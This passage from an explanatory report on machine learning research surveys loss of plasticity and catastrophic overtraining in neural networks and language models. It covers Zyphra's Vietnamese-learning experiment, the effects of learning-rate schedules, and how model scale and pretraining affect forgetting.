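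Periodically, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest estimated contribution, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit therefore doesn't affect the network's outputs until training changes its outgoing weights. Because its contribution starts at zero, the algorithm protects it from replacement for a fixed number of updates. Replacements are rare. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 10⁻⁵ per unit per update, or about one unit every 200 updates.

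This was enough to remove the loss of plasticity in both image experiments, and adding a small penalty on large weights removed most of it for the walking robot. The penalty alone also helped in many cases, as did shrink and perturb. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) propose in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* that replay can help too. Dohare and colleagues conclude that the problem is not intrinsic to deep networks, which counts against the strongest form of the foreclosure claim, that large-scale pretraining makes later revision impossible.

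None of these tests shows that continual backpropagation cures forgetting, although Sutton has since claimed that its ideas do. The CIFAR-100 network kept training on its old classes so that forgetting would not affect the result. In the task with pairs of classes, the team tested the network only on the current pair, not on whether it could still tell cats from houses.

A language model might also receive only a handful of updates while it is in use, which is very different from learning 2,000 unrelated tasks. Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks, and that a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. Larger networks also kept more of their plasticity in their tests. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) found the same, but even networks too large for a single GPU lost some plasticity on simple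 image tasks.

### Testing language models on Vietnamese

For *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning*, researchers at the San Francisco AI company Zyphra tested how far size protects language models from losing their ability to learn. They trained eight GPT-style models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the embeddings, the table of weights that converts tokens into numbers for the rest of the network.

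The model trained on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle of 40 billion tokens, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded the copy. Vietnamese was therefore still new to the main model at every test.

The researchers scored each copy by the area under its loss curve on Vietnamese text held back from training, which amounts to its average loss over the run. A model that learns quickly gets a lower (better) score than one that reaches the same final loss slowly. They then compared each score with the same model's score after its first cycle.

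Most models at first got better at learning Vietnamese as their pretraining went on, presumably because what they learned from the eight languages carried over. But every model eventually got worse at it. The smallest began to decline right after its first cycle, while the model with 106 million weights kept improving until its eighth.

To locate the turning point more exactly, the researchers added tests after Chinese and German as well as Russian, smoothed the results and took the lowest point of each curve as the onset of plasticity loss. They then fitted a formula to the eight onsets:

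T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the onset, measured in blocks of 5 billion tokens, and P is the number of weights outside the embeddings. For a model with 1 billion such weights, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, so T is 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

| Weights outside embeddings | Measured onset (billion tokens) | Onset from the formula (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 30 | 22 |
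| 12 million | 30 | 47 |
| 27 million | 80 | 93 |
| 39 million | 90 | 124 |
| 53 million | 270 | 160 |
| 83 million | 270 | 230 |
| 106 million | 310 | 282 |
| 314 million | 590 | 692 |
| 1 billion | not tested | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | not tested | 9,000 |
| 8 billion | not tested | 10,000 |

Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the number of weights delays the onset of plasticity loss by only 77%. Zyphra concludes that making models larger is an inefficient way to prevent this loss.

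### Extending the formula to commercial models

Meta trained Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives an onset of 10 trillion tokens for a model of that size, so Llama 3 8B would already be past it. Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights, and its 5.5 trillion tokens of initial pretraining would be well below the onset of about 32 trillion that the formula gives. If the formula holds, the models most at risk are small ones that developers train for a very long time to make them cheap to run.

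But a model with 8 billion weights is 25 times the size of the largest one the researchers tested, and the formula is not very accurate even within the tested range. At 53 million weights, it gives an onset of 160 billion tokens, while the measured onset was 270 billion.

The extrapolation also depends heavily on the choice of curve. The researchers tried three others, and a straight line fitted the eight points almost as well. For 8 billion weights, the straight line gives an onset of about 14 trillion tokens, while a curve that rises by a fixed amount each time the model grows tenfold gives 0.9 trillion. They preferred their formula because it best predicted each point from the other seven, which is a sensible test but gives little evidence about models so much larger.

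The diminishing returns are also uncertain. The fit uses only eight points, and the standard error on the exponent is about 0.10, so the data are compatible with an exponent of 1, in which case the onset would rise in proportion to size.

Zyphra cites earlier work by other researchers in which models with 1 billion weights became worse at fine-tuning after training on more than 2 trillion tokens, an effect called catastrophic overtraining. That is close to the formula's prediction of 1.8 trillion, although the earlier work used a different kind of test.

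### How much ability is lost

The onset is less serious than it sounds, because a model is at its best at learning Vietnamese at that point and can remain better than it was early in training for some time afterwards. The model with 27 million weights reached its best score after about 80 billion tokens, but its score did not return to the first-cycle level until 320 billion, four times as many. If Llama 3 8B followed the same pattern, 15 trillion tokens would be only one and a half times its onset, and it might still have most of its gains in the ability to learn.

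Those gains were small to begin with. At its best, the model with 53 million weights improved on its first-cycle score by 0.5%, and the one with 314 million by a little over 1.5%. By comparison, going from 5 million weights to 12 million improved the score by about 7%. Changing a single earlier language also had a larger effect than some of these gains. For the model with 27 million weights, the Vietnamese score was 2% worse after Japanese than after English, so the researchers tested only after languages that helped about equally.

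A 1% difference in loss can still matter, because loss falls slowly late in training and closing the gap may take a lot of extra data. But nothing in these figures resembles the collapse of the walking robot. They suggest that the model would need somewhat more data or computing to learn a language, which supports reading "foreclose" as a fairly modest increase in the resources needed for revision.

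The declines also came after a very large amount of training for models of this size. A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. The decline in the model with 314 million weights began at almost 1,900. Zyphra acknowledges that declines generally begin after more tokens than such rules recommend. However, developers often train far beyond those recommendations, and Llama 3 8B was also trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight.

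Two features of the experiment make its results harder to apply to commercial models. The first is the constant learning rate. Developers usually lower the rate over the course of pretraining, so that the weights settle, and raise it again if they resume. The researchers chose their rates using runs of 5 billion tokens on English, and the best rate for a short run may be too high for one a hundred times longer. But lowering the rate does not necessarily prevent loss of plasticity. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, Dohare and colleagues lowered the rate in steps after each new group of classes and raised it again for the next, and the network still lost plasticity.

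The second is that learning Vietnamese was the only test. Learning a language from 5 billion tokens is a much bigger task than most revisions, which might involve a few thousand documents about a new product or law. A model could become slower at learning languages without becoming slower at these smaller revisions.

### Looking for a cause inside the models

The researchers also found that the changes that accompany plasticity loss in image networks appear in language models, but not reliably enough to explain the decline.

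Average weight size generally grew during training, but it did not consistently track the models' ability to learn Vietnamese. In the model with 53 million weights, it grew while that ability was still improving. In the model with 106 million, it shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while that ability was declining. Penalties on large weights may still help. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the strength of the penalty during pretraining affects how well a model learns from fine-tuning.

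The team counted a unit as dormant if its average output was at most 1% of the average for its layer. In the model with 53 million weights, over 95% of the units in one layer went dormant, and in the model with 106 million, nearly 80% did. Yet the model with 12 million weights had the worst decline, and its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle.

They also looked at attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. An attention head can fail by spreading its weight almost evenly over all the tokens, so that it only averages them, or by putting nearly all of it on a few. The researchers measured this with entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of attention each token receives, which is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. Heads with very low entropy became more common in the model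 with 53 million weights and less common in the one with 106 million. Heads with very high entropy became more common before the decline in the larger model, but after it had begun in the one with 12 million.

It might be better to test directly how much a network can still learn than to measure these symptoms. *Local Redundancy* (2026) does this by measuring how far a network can reduce its loss on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise. Over thousands of image tasks, this measure predicted later accuracy better than weight size, dormant units or redundancy among units did. It is a promising way to choose between saved versions of a model, though it predicts a decline without explaining it.

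*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* offers a theoretical explanation, in which ordinary training gets trapped in regions of parameter space it cannot leave. Some traps are caused by frozen units, which no longer respond to their inputs. Others are caused by cloned units, which have identical incoming and outgoing weights. Every correction changes both clones in the same way, so they stay identical. Adding noise separates them, which may be part of why shrink and perturb works.

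### Abrupt and gradual change

Most experiments on plasticity switch suddenly between tasks, but real change is often slower. For example, a word usually gains a new meaning while people still use the old one. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that abrupt switches exaggerate the loss of plasticity.

In one of Liu and Mou's tests, a network memorised random labels for images of handwritten digits, and each new task assigned new labels. When the labels changed abruptly, its accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when the researchers blended each set of labels into the next, moving 2% of the way at each step, but larger steps gave worse results. Mixing examples from the old and new tasks had a similar benefit in a small language model that had to learn a series of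 ciphers.

One explanation for why a network adapts more easily to small changes in its task than to sudden ones is that training settles its weights in a region that works well for the current task. If the task changes slightly, the weights are still close to a good region for the new task and can move there. After a sudden change, they may get stuck in a worse region.

Abrupt changes in the task clearly matter, but they cannot be the only reason networks lose the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues ran a test in which one input bit flipped at a time, and networks with six common types of unit all got worse at it, though these networks had just five hidden units. The team's walking robot also failed on a floor that never changed.

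Zyphra tested the objection on language models by mixing all eight languages into one unchanging stream. The three models trained this way, with 5 million, 12 million and 27 million weights, all eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The largest of the three fell back to its starting level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion before. So abrupt switches seem to make the decline happen sooner, but ordinary pretraining on a fixed mixture can also cause it, at least in very small models.

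A developer can partly control how quickly a deployed model's training data changes. News arrives gradually, and a developer could train on it in small steps, mixed with older text. If a hospital wants a model to learn its records system, the new material arrives all at once, but the developer could still introduce it gradually by slowly increasing its share of the training data.

### The role of the output layer

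Several papers since June have looked for the cause of plasticity loss or for signs of it in pretrained models. None repeats the Vietnamese experiment with larger models.

Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, traced a cause of small image networks losing their ability to learn. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a function that is often flat for negative values. When the labels change, the network is confidently wrong, and training reduces the error partly by lowering the sums in the units that supported the old answers. After many switches, many sums are deep in the flat range, where changing a unit's weights hardly affects its output, so the unit stops learning.

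To test this, Nakatsuka and Kubo altered only the slopes that training uses to calculate its corrections, without changing the network's outputs at that moment. Giving a worn-out network its early slopes raised its accuracy on the next task by 21 to 76 percentage points, depending on the setting. Giving a young network the worn-out slopes lowered its accuracy by 6 to 68 points. Because the intervention worked in both directions, it is much stronger evidence than a correlation.

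However, the explanation does not directly apply to language models, which use the same output layer for everything they learn. When Nakatsuka and Kubo tested a small language model, only interventions on the parts shared between tasks worked.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, also found a problem in the output layer, this time in pretrained language models. The output layer turns a model's internal state into a score for each possible token. During training, the error signal has to pass back through the same layer before it can correct anything earlier in the network. If g is the error signal and w the matrix of output weights, the fraction that gets through is

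‖wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²

averaged over the tokens of a task. If training halves the weights along the directions that a task needs, only a quarter as much gets through for that task.

Ren and colleagues continued training on about 100 million tokens from PubMed, a database of medical research. As training went on, less of the signal got through for mathematics, programming and general questions, and the model learned these subjects more slowly, though it did not slow down at learning more PubMed text. Restoring the output layer from before the medical training recovered part of the model's ability to learn the other subjects. Models whose transmission had declined more gained more from this reset.

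This decline came from specialised training after pretraining, and took only a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of tokens in Zyphra's experiment, so it is not evidence that long pretraining reduces a network's ability to learn. But it may matter more for revision, because updating a model on one subject could make it harder to update later on a different one. Resetting the output layer is not yet a practical solution. Ren and colleagues use it only to diagnose the problem, and leave open how to restore plasticity while keeping what the model has just learned.

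An average score could also hide a model's inability to learn a particular skill. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, continued training small public language models on plain text and waited before introducing examples of a skill they had not yet learned. The longer the wait, the longer the models took to learn the skill, and past a certain point they did not learn it at all. Their loss on ordinary text kept falling smoothly throughout, so it gave no sign of the problem. Randomising the weights that decide where attention goes made the skill learnable again in all six attempts. Dong is an independent researcher, and many of the results rest on only two to six runs each, so they need repeating. If they replicate, a model could learn Vietnamese only slightly more slowly yet be unable to learn a specific skill that a revision requires.

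## Why can longer pretraining make a model easier to damage?

A model can still learn but become harder to revise if each update destroys more of what it already knew. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that this damage can grow with the length of pretraining, until extra pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

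### A better base model and a worse assistant

Springer and colleagues' main example is OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights whose checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) are public. They took six checkpoints, saved after 41 billion to about 3 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of instructions and responses. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the one with the best score on AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares the fine-tuned model's answers with those of a reference model.

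Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always gave a better model. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its scores roughly matched those of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

The team also trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images. With longer pretraining, scores on the image tasks kept rising, but the models also lost more of their other abilities. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, this loss outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining.

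A model with 7 billion weights showed no such drop at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. OLMo-1B began to decline at around 2.5 trillion tokens, and if that threshold rises in proportion to size, a 7-billion-weight model would begin to decline at about 17 trillion. So it is unclear from this test whether larger models avoid the drop or this one had not trained for long enough.

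### Damage from changes of a fixed size

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all come from a single run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 million to 90 million weights, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run.

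They then added the same amount of random noise to the finished weights for every training length and measured how much worse the models became at predicting web text. The noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer, an effect Springer and colleagues call progressive sensitivity. Adding noise involves no training, so the damage cannot come from a failure to learn.

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern on tasks including mathematics, code and question answering. At a given rate, the weights moved about the same distance however long the model had been pretrained. The models with more pretraining lost more because a change of the same size did them more damage.

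Sensitivity does not make longer pretraining a mistake by itself, because the model is also improving. These invented numbers show how the two effects combine:

| Pretraining tokens (invented) | Loss before the change | Damage from the change | Loss after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 3.00 | 0.02 | 3.02 |
| 20 billion | 2.90 | 0.05 | 2.95 |
| 40 billion | 2.85 | 0.12 | 2.97 |
| 80 billion | 2.83 | 0.20 | 3.03 |

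Going from 20 billion to 40 billion tokens lowers the original model's loss by 0.05 but adds 0.07 to the damage, so the modified model gets worse. As pretraining gets longer, the modified model's loss falls and then rises, even though the original model keeps improving. With a smaller modification, the loss starts rising later. If the damage were a quarter as large in every row, the final losses would be about 3.01, 2.91, 2.88 and 2.88, and extra pretraining would stop helping only in the last row.

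### Steeper valleys

One explanation for the growing damage is that pretraining ends in a narrower valley. If pretraining has settled at a low point, moving the weights a small distance d raises the loss by approximately

½ × κ × d²

where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the move. With d = 0.1, a curvature of 10 gives damage of 0.05, while a curvature of 40 gives 0.20. Researchers call a model in a region of high curvature sharp.

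In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature along the path that fine-tuning on code took. In models with 60 million weights, this curvature rose as pretraining went on.

Curvature explains the trend better than it explains the exact amount of damage. In the 30-million-weight models that Springer and colleagues examined, large changes did much more harm than the formula predicts. Watts and colleagues usually found less harm than it predicts. The two teams used different models and fine-tuning data, and neither result suggests that a developer could forecast the side effects of a revision from curvature alone.

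### The linear theory

Springer and colleagues also proved that overtraining can occur in a much simpler two-layer network that only multiplies and adds. Such a network learns the features of its task one after another, strongest first. A feature of strength σ adds σ² to the loss until the network learns it.

The network stores each feature as a product of weights in its two layers, so the weights in one layer amplify any noise in the other. With d features in the full task and noise of standard deviation γ, learning one more feature changes the loss after noise by

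2dγ²σ − σ²

For d = 100 and γ = 0.05, learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss by 0.5σ − σ². A feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, but one of strength 0.4 raises it by 0.04. The model learns weak features last, so after some point each new feature adds more to the loss through sensitivity than it removes.

Unlike noise, fine-tuning pulls features towards particular values. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the pretraining task and 3 in the new task. If the network learned the feature during pretraining, fine-tuning moves its strength from 1 to 3, which leaves an error of (3 − 1)² = 4 on the original task. In this theory, a network that stopped pretraining before learning the feature doesn't learn it during fine-tuning either, so its strength stays at 0 and the error on the original task is only (0 − 1)² = 1.

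The total damage is a sum of squares like this one, with a term for each feature the network has learned, so it can only grow as pretraining adds features. Overtraining also requires that learning a feature in pretraining leave the fine-tuned network worse at the original task. In this idealised arithmetic, that happens only if the new task requires the feature at more than twice its old strength. The formal proof assumes more than four times, to allow for approximations. A revision that adjusts features only slightly would not meet this condition.

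Penalizing movement away from the pretrained network reduces the damage. With a penalty of strength λ, the feature in the example settles at (3 + λ)/(1 + λ). For λ = 3 this is 1.5, so the error on the original task falls from 4 to 0.25, and having learned the feature is an advantage again. But the feature moves only a quarter of the way to its new value, which leaves an error of 2.25 on the new task.

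Real language models can learn new features during fine-tuning, so the theory shows one way overtraining could happen but doesn't prove that it must happen in these models.

### Does a better fine-tuning rate remove the effect?

A developer would normally fine-tune a more sensitive model with a lower learning rate. Halving the rate roughly halves the distance the weights move, which cuts the damage to about a quarter under the curvature formula. So if longer pretraining quadruples the curvature, a developer could offset the added damage by halving the rate, provided the model still learns the new task.

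Springer and colleagues tested this on their 30-million-weight models by choosing the learning rate that worked best for each new task. With longer pretraining, prediction of web text still eventually got worse after training on four of the six tasks: mathematics, code, film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Performance on the new task got worse for two of the six. Only answering questions about social situations showed neither problem. Choosing a good learning rate therefore removes the effect only sometimes.

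For a stricter test, Watts and colleagues fine-tuned models with 20 million to 150 million weights at a wide range of learning rates, then compared how much the models had forgotten when they had learned the new task equally well. Under standard pretraining, models trained on more tokens were more fragile. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the original study, so the replication is not fully independent.

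Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, show that a low learning rate can help even when the model fits the fine-tuning data equally well. They fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion weights each at different rates and compared the results at the same training loss. The models fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general abilities, and their internal representations drifted less. But they did not compare how well the models performed on new instructions, so a rate that does equally well on the training data might still produce a worse assistant.

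### Is the cause the tokens or the learning rate?

Rofin and colleagues attribute much of the increase in fragility after longer pretraining to how developers lower the learning rate, and they dispute that the number of pretraining tokens is the cause.

A high learning rate prevents training from settling in a narrow valley of the loss. In a valley with curvature κ, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηκ. With κ = 50 and η = 0.1, the multiplier is −4, so each step overshoots and lands four times as far away on the other side. With η = 0.01, the multiplier is 0.5, and the weights settle. Lowering the rate therefore lets a model settle in sharper regions than it could before. Language model training is more complicated, but the prediction is easy to test.

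The developers of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, held the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens before lowering it. Rofin and colleagues found that the model's sensitivity to random noise stayed flat through the constant phase and rose sharply once the rate fell. The amount it forgot during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Noise sensitivity followed the same pattern in Apertus, a model with 8 billion weights. If the number of tokens alone were responsible, sensitivity should have risen during the constant phase too. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

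The largest related tests concern quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. Like the noise experiment, it changes the weights without teaching the model anything. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) studied models with up to 32 billion weights and up to 15 trillion tokens of pretraining. The damage from rounding rose most sharply when developers lowered the learning rate, largely regardless of how many tokens the model had already trained on.

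Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained their own models with 160 million weights, holding the learning rate constant and then lowering it quickly. Models trained on 10 billion to 100 billion tokens had similar damage from rounding. They argue that the learning rate caused the effect that earlier researchers attributed to the data.

This criticism applies strongly to OLMo-1B, where the number of tokens and the learning rate changed together. It applies less directly to the small models that Springer and colleagues trained, because they all finished at a learning rate of zero. But the rate fell gradually, so the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates.

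The number of training tokens probably still matters in very small models trained for a very long time. With the constant-then-falling schedule, rounding still did more damage to models with 70 million weights as the number of tokens rose, though the increase was slower. Watts and colleagues used a similar schedule on models with 60 million weights and found them most sensitive to rounding at the largest token counts, which reached 3,200 tokens per weight. The 160-million-weight models that showed no increase were trained on at most about 600 tokens per weight.

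Either cause produces the same difficulty for someone revising a finished model, because most developers lower the learning rate before release. But the distinction matters for whether pretraining forecloses revision, because developers can change a learning rate schedule without giving up large-scale pretraining.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the models pretrained with a constant learning rate scored 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best models with a falling rate. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above them, even though the team searched for the best fine-tuning rate for every model. The differences are small, but they show the same reversal as OLMo-1B, in which the better base model becomes the worse assistant,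 and they extend it to a larger model.

Sensitivity can also fall later in training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tracked SmolLM3 through its later training stages and found that rounding did less damage after training on longer texts, much more after reasoning training, and then less after instruction tuning and preference training. A released assistant may therefore be more or less fragile than its base model. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned base models, so their results do not directly measure the effect of revising a model that has already gone through post-training.

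### Changing the route instead of the model

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) independently replicated this result on OLMo-1B in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, but strongly challenged its interpretation. They took checkpoints from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them on two instruction datasets, Anthropic-HH and Tulu. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance again fell as pretraining got longer.

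They then made the switch from pretraining to fine-tuning gradual, by training on a weighted mixture of the two losses:

(1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

The weight α rises steadily from 0 to 1 and then stays there, so early corrections mostly protect the old abilities, while later ones train only for the new task. With this method, longer pretraining no longer reduced performance and sometimes improved it. The best result on Tulu came from the final checkpoint, which should have been the most overtrained. Replay, which mixes in a constant share of pretraining data throughout fine-tuning, also reduced the decline.

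So the last checkpoint could still be revised, and much of the harm came from an abrupt change of task. This fits Liu and Mou's finding that networks adapt better to gradual change. But the remedy requires pretraining data, or something close to it, which people revising another company's model often don't have. It also uses more computing at the start of fine-tuning.

Developers have a commercial reason to accept some fragility. Small models are cheap to run, so developers can let them attempt a problem several times. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time, and a model twice its size solves it 45% of the time. Two attempts by the smaller model cost about as much as one by the larger, and give a 1 − 0.7² = 51% chance of at least one success.

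In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) used 106 models with fewer than 1 billion weights to work out the best use of computing when a model makes such repeated attempts. They found that developers should train much smaller models for much longer than the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight suggests. This held after fine-tuning, even though the overtrained models were harder to fine-tune. Their measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so it suits tasks where someone can recognise the right answer. On such tasks, developers who care mainly about performance for a given amount of computing have good reason to choose the kind of model most at risk of overtraining.

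### Fragile or slow to learn?

Longer pretraining may cause both fragility and loss of plasticity, but the two are different. Fragility concerns what a model loses, which is all the noise experiment measured. Zyphra's Vietnamese test measured only how well a model learned.

A model can become more fragile while getting better at learning. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as quicker both to pick up new features and to lose old ones. The linear theory gives the same result. In the earlier example, the network with more pretraining ends up worse at the original task but learns the new one perfectly, while the network that lacks the feature is left with an error of 9 on the new task.

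The OLMo-1B result on AlpacaEval is consistent with either problem. A good answer to an instruction depends on both the new habit of following instructions and knowledge from pretraining, so a lower score could mean that the model learned less of the habit or lost more of the knowledge. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that, after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, loss on held-out examples from that dataset kept falling with longer pretraining, while loss on a different set of conversations levelled off or rose slightly. That looks more like fragility than difficulty in learning. The effect is also milder, since assistants built from later checkpoints won nearly half their comparisons with the one built from the final checkpoint.

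The results on the two small-model tasks where new learning got worse are also ambiguous. The networks may have become less able to learn, or fine-tuning may have damaged older features that the new tasks needed. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to try many learning rates and report both the best performance a model can reach on the new task and how much it forgets at a given level of performance. Watts and colleagues did this for forgetting. A developer who sees only that a revision has gone badly might raise the learning rate to help the model learn, which would damage a fragile model further.

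## Do scale and pretraining protect old abilities?

Large language models such as Olmo 3 still work after a sequence of very different kinds of training, from predicting general text to reinforcement learning. In his essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues that such a sequence "simply would not work" if each stage badly damaged earlier abilities or the capacity to learn new ones.

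Lampinen thinks continual learning research focused for too long on small networks, sometimes with only a few layers. In his view, scale and pretraining have greatly reduced forgetting and loss of plasticity but have not eliminated either. He now thinks the weak point is that what a model has already learned does too little to speed up later learning.

This does not directly contradict the evidence that longer pretraining makes models more fragile. Lampinen mainly compares pretrained networks with untrained ones, while Springer and colleagues compare longer pretraining with shorter pretraining. A pretrained model could forget less than an untrained one but more than one pretrained for less time.

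### Why a larger network might interfere less

Lampinen's explanation is that in wider networks, the corrections for different tasks are sparser and closer to perpendicular, so they interfere with each other less. In the earlier example with two weights, correcting one answer changed the other by the square of the overlap between the inputs. For two directions chosen at random among n weights, the squared overlap averages 1/n, so the average side effect would be 0.1 with 10 weights and 0.001 with 1,000. Corrections for real tasks do not point in random directions, so this shows only that a larger network has more room to keep them apart.

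*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), which Lampinen co-wrote, studies how networks use that room. In its simplified theory, a network can hold a fixed number of features and keeps the most useful ones. A feature's usefulness is how often its task appears multiplied by how much the feature reduces that task's loss. Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and has four features, which reduce its loss by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. Their usefulness is 0.9, 0.45, 0.225 and 0.09. A rare task makes up the other 10% and has one feature, which reduces its loss by 1, so that feature's usefulness is 0.1. A network with room for three features learns only features for the common task, and one with room for four also learns the one for the rare task.

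The team then pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens, adding examples of an artificial task at controlled frequencies. Each example contained two tokens from a set of 100, and the model had to compare their positions in a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the task when examples were rare.

In runs where 100 examples arrived together every 100 batches of text, the smaller models lost more of what they had learned between sets of examples. Huang and colleagues measured how closely the corrections from ordinary text matched the direction that the artificial task needed, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In the neurons most involved in the task, the match averaged 0.10 but varied widely for the model with 20 million weights, and averaged almost exactly 0 for the one with 1 billion.

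This is good evidence that size reduces interference during pretraining, but a revision after release is a harder case. In the theory, once the model has learned common text and makes few errors on it, training on that text stops overwriting the rare task. A model makes more errors on new material, so training on it produces large corrections. The rare task also keeps appearing during pretraining, whereas old material reappears after release only if developers replay it.

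*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also concludes that a model needs enough capacity to learn without forgetting. It attributes forgetting to drift on the pretraining data, and replay can greatly reduce this drift. However, most of its experiments involved teaching a single new task to models with at most 46 million weights.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, ran one of the clearest early tests of how size affects forgetting. They pretrained networks on about 14 million photographs in roughly 26,000 categories, then fine-tuned each network on five CIFAR-10 classes, including aeroplanes and cats, and afterwards on the other five, including dogs and ships.

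Among pretrained networks of one design, the smallest (5.7 million weights) lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five classes, while the largest (86.7 million) lost less than 0.5%. In an earlier study, a network without this pretraining lost nearly 40% without replay and 5% with it. The largest network also learned ten tasks in a row from CIFAR-100 with an average loss of 1.8% per task.

Larger pretrained networks also start out more accurate, which might explain why they forget less. To test this, Ramasesh and colleagues stopped the first round of fine-tuning early, so that pretrained networks only matched the accuracy of networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks still forgot less, and the larger ones forgot least. Among networks trained from scratch, size made no clear difference to forgetting.

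So extra room did not help by itself. In the internal representations of a network trained from scratch, the average overlap between classes from the two tasks was 0.907, compared with 0.466 in a pretrained network of the same design. Pretraining seems to teach a network to use its room to keep classes apart, which may explain why extra room alone was not enough, though this evidence is only a correlation.

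Ramasesh and colleagues also found that longer pretraining reduced forgetting in every setting they tried, which seems to contradict catastrophic overtraining. But their main tests measured forgetting of a task learned after pretraining. Springer and colleagues measured damage to the abilities that pretraining itself had produced. When Ramasesh and colleagues looked at those abilities, in an appendix, the results were much worse:

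| Network | Accuracy on the pretraining task | After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | After fine-tuning on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 5.7 million weights | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Vision transformer, 19.6 million | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
| Vision transformer, 86.7 million | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| ResNet, 62.6 million | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

Size helped here too, since the largest vision transformer kept far more of its accuracy than the smallest. But it still lost over a third of its accuracy after learning to read house numbers, and the largest ResNet lost nearly all of its accuracy. Training on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy less, probably because its photographs resemble the pretraining images. This appendix is more relevant than the main result to someone revising a language model, because most of what they want to keep comes from pretraining.

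The same paper includes a preliminary test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion weights. The team fine-tuned them on film reviews and then on Wikipedia, and larger models again did better on the two combined, though the improvement with size followed a different pattern than in image networks.

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021) found a similar benefit in models that classify text. They trained two copies of a small language model, one pretrained and one with random weights, on five topic classification tasks in a row. Both copies started at about the same accuracy on the first task, but the pretrained one forgot much less of it. Larger models and more varied pretraining data also reduced forgetting. But even pretrained models forgot considerably more on a sequence of 15 very different language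 tasks.

Mehta and colleagues traced the benefit to wider valleys in the loss, where changing the weights does less harm. They compared pretrained networks with randomly initialized ones and measured the loss on newly learned tasks. The narrowing valleys described in the previous section were in the loss on pretraining text, measured as pretraining went on. Pretraining could therefore widen the valley for new tasks while narrowing the one for its own data.

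### Robots that relearn quickly

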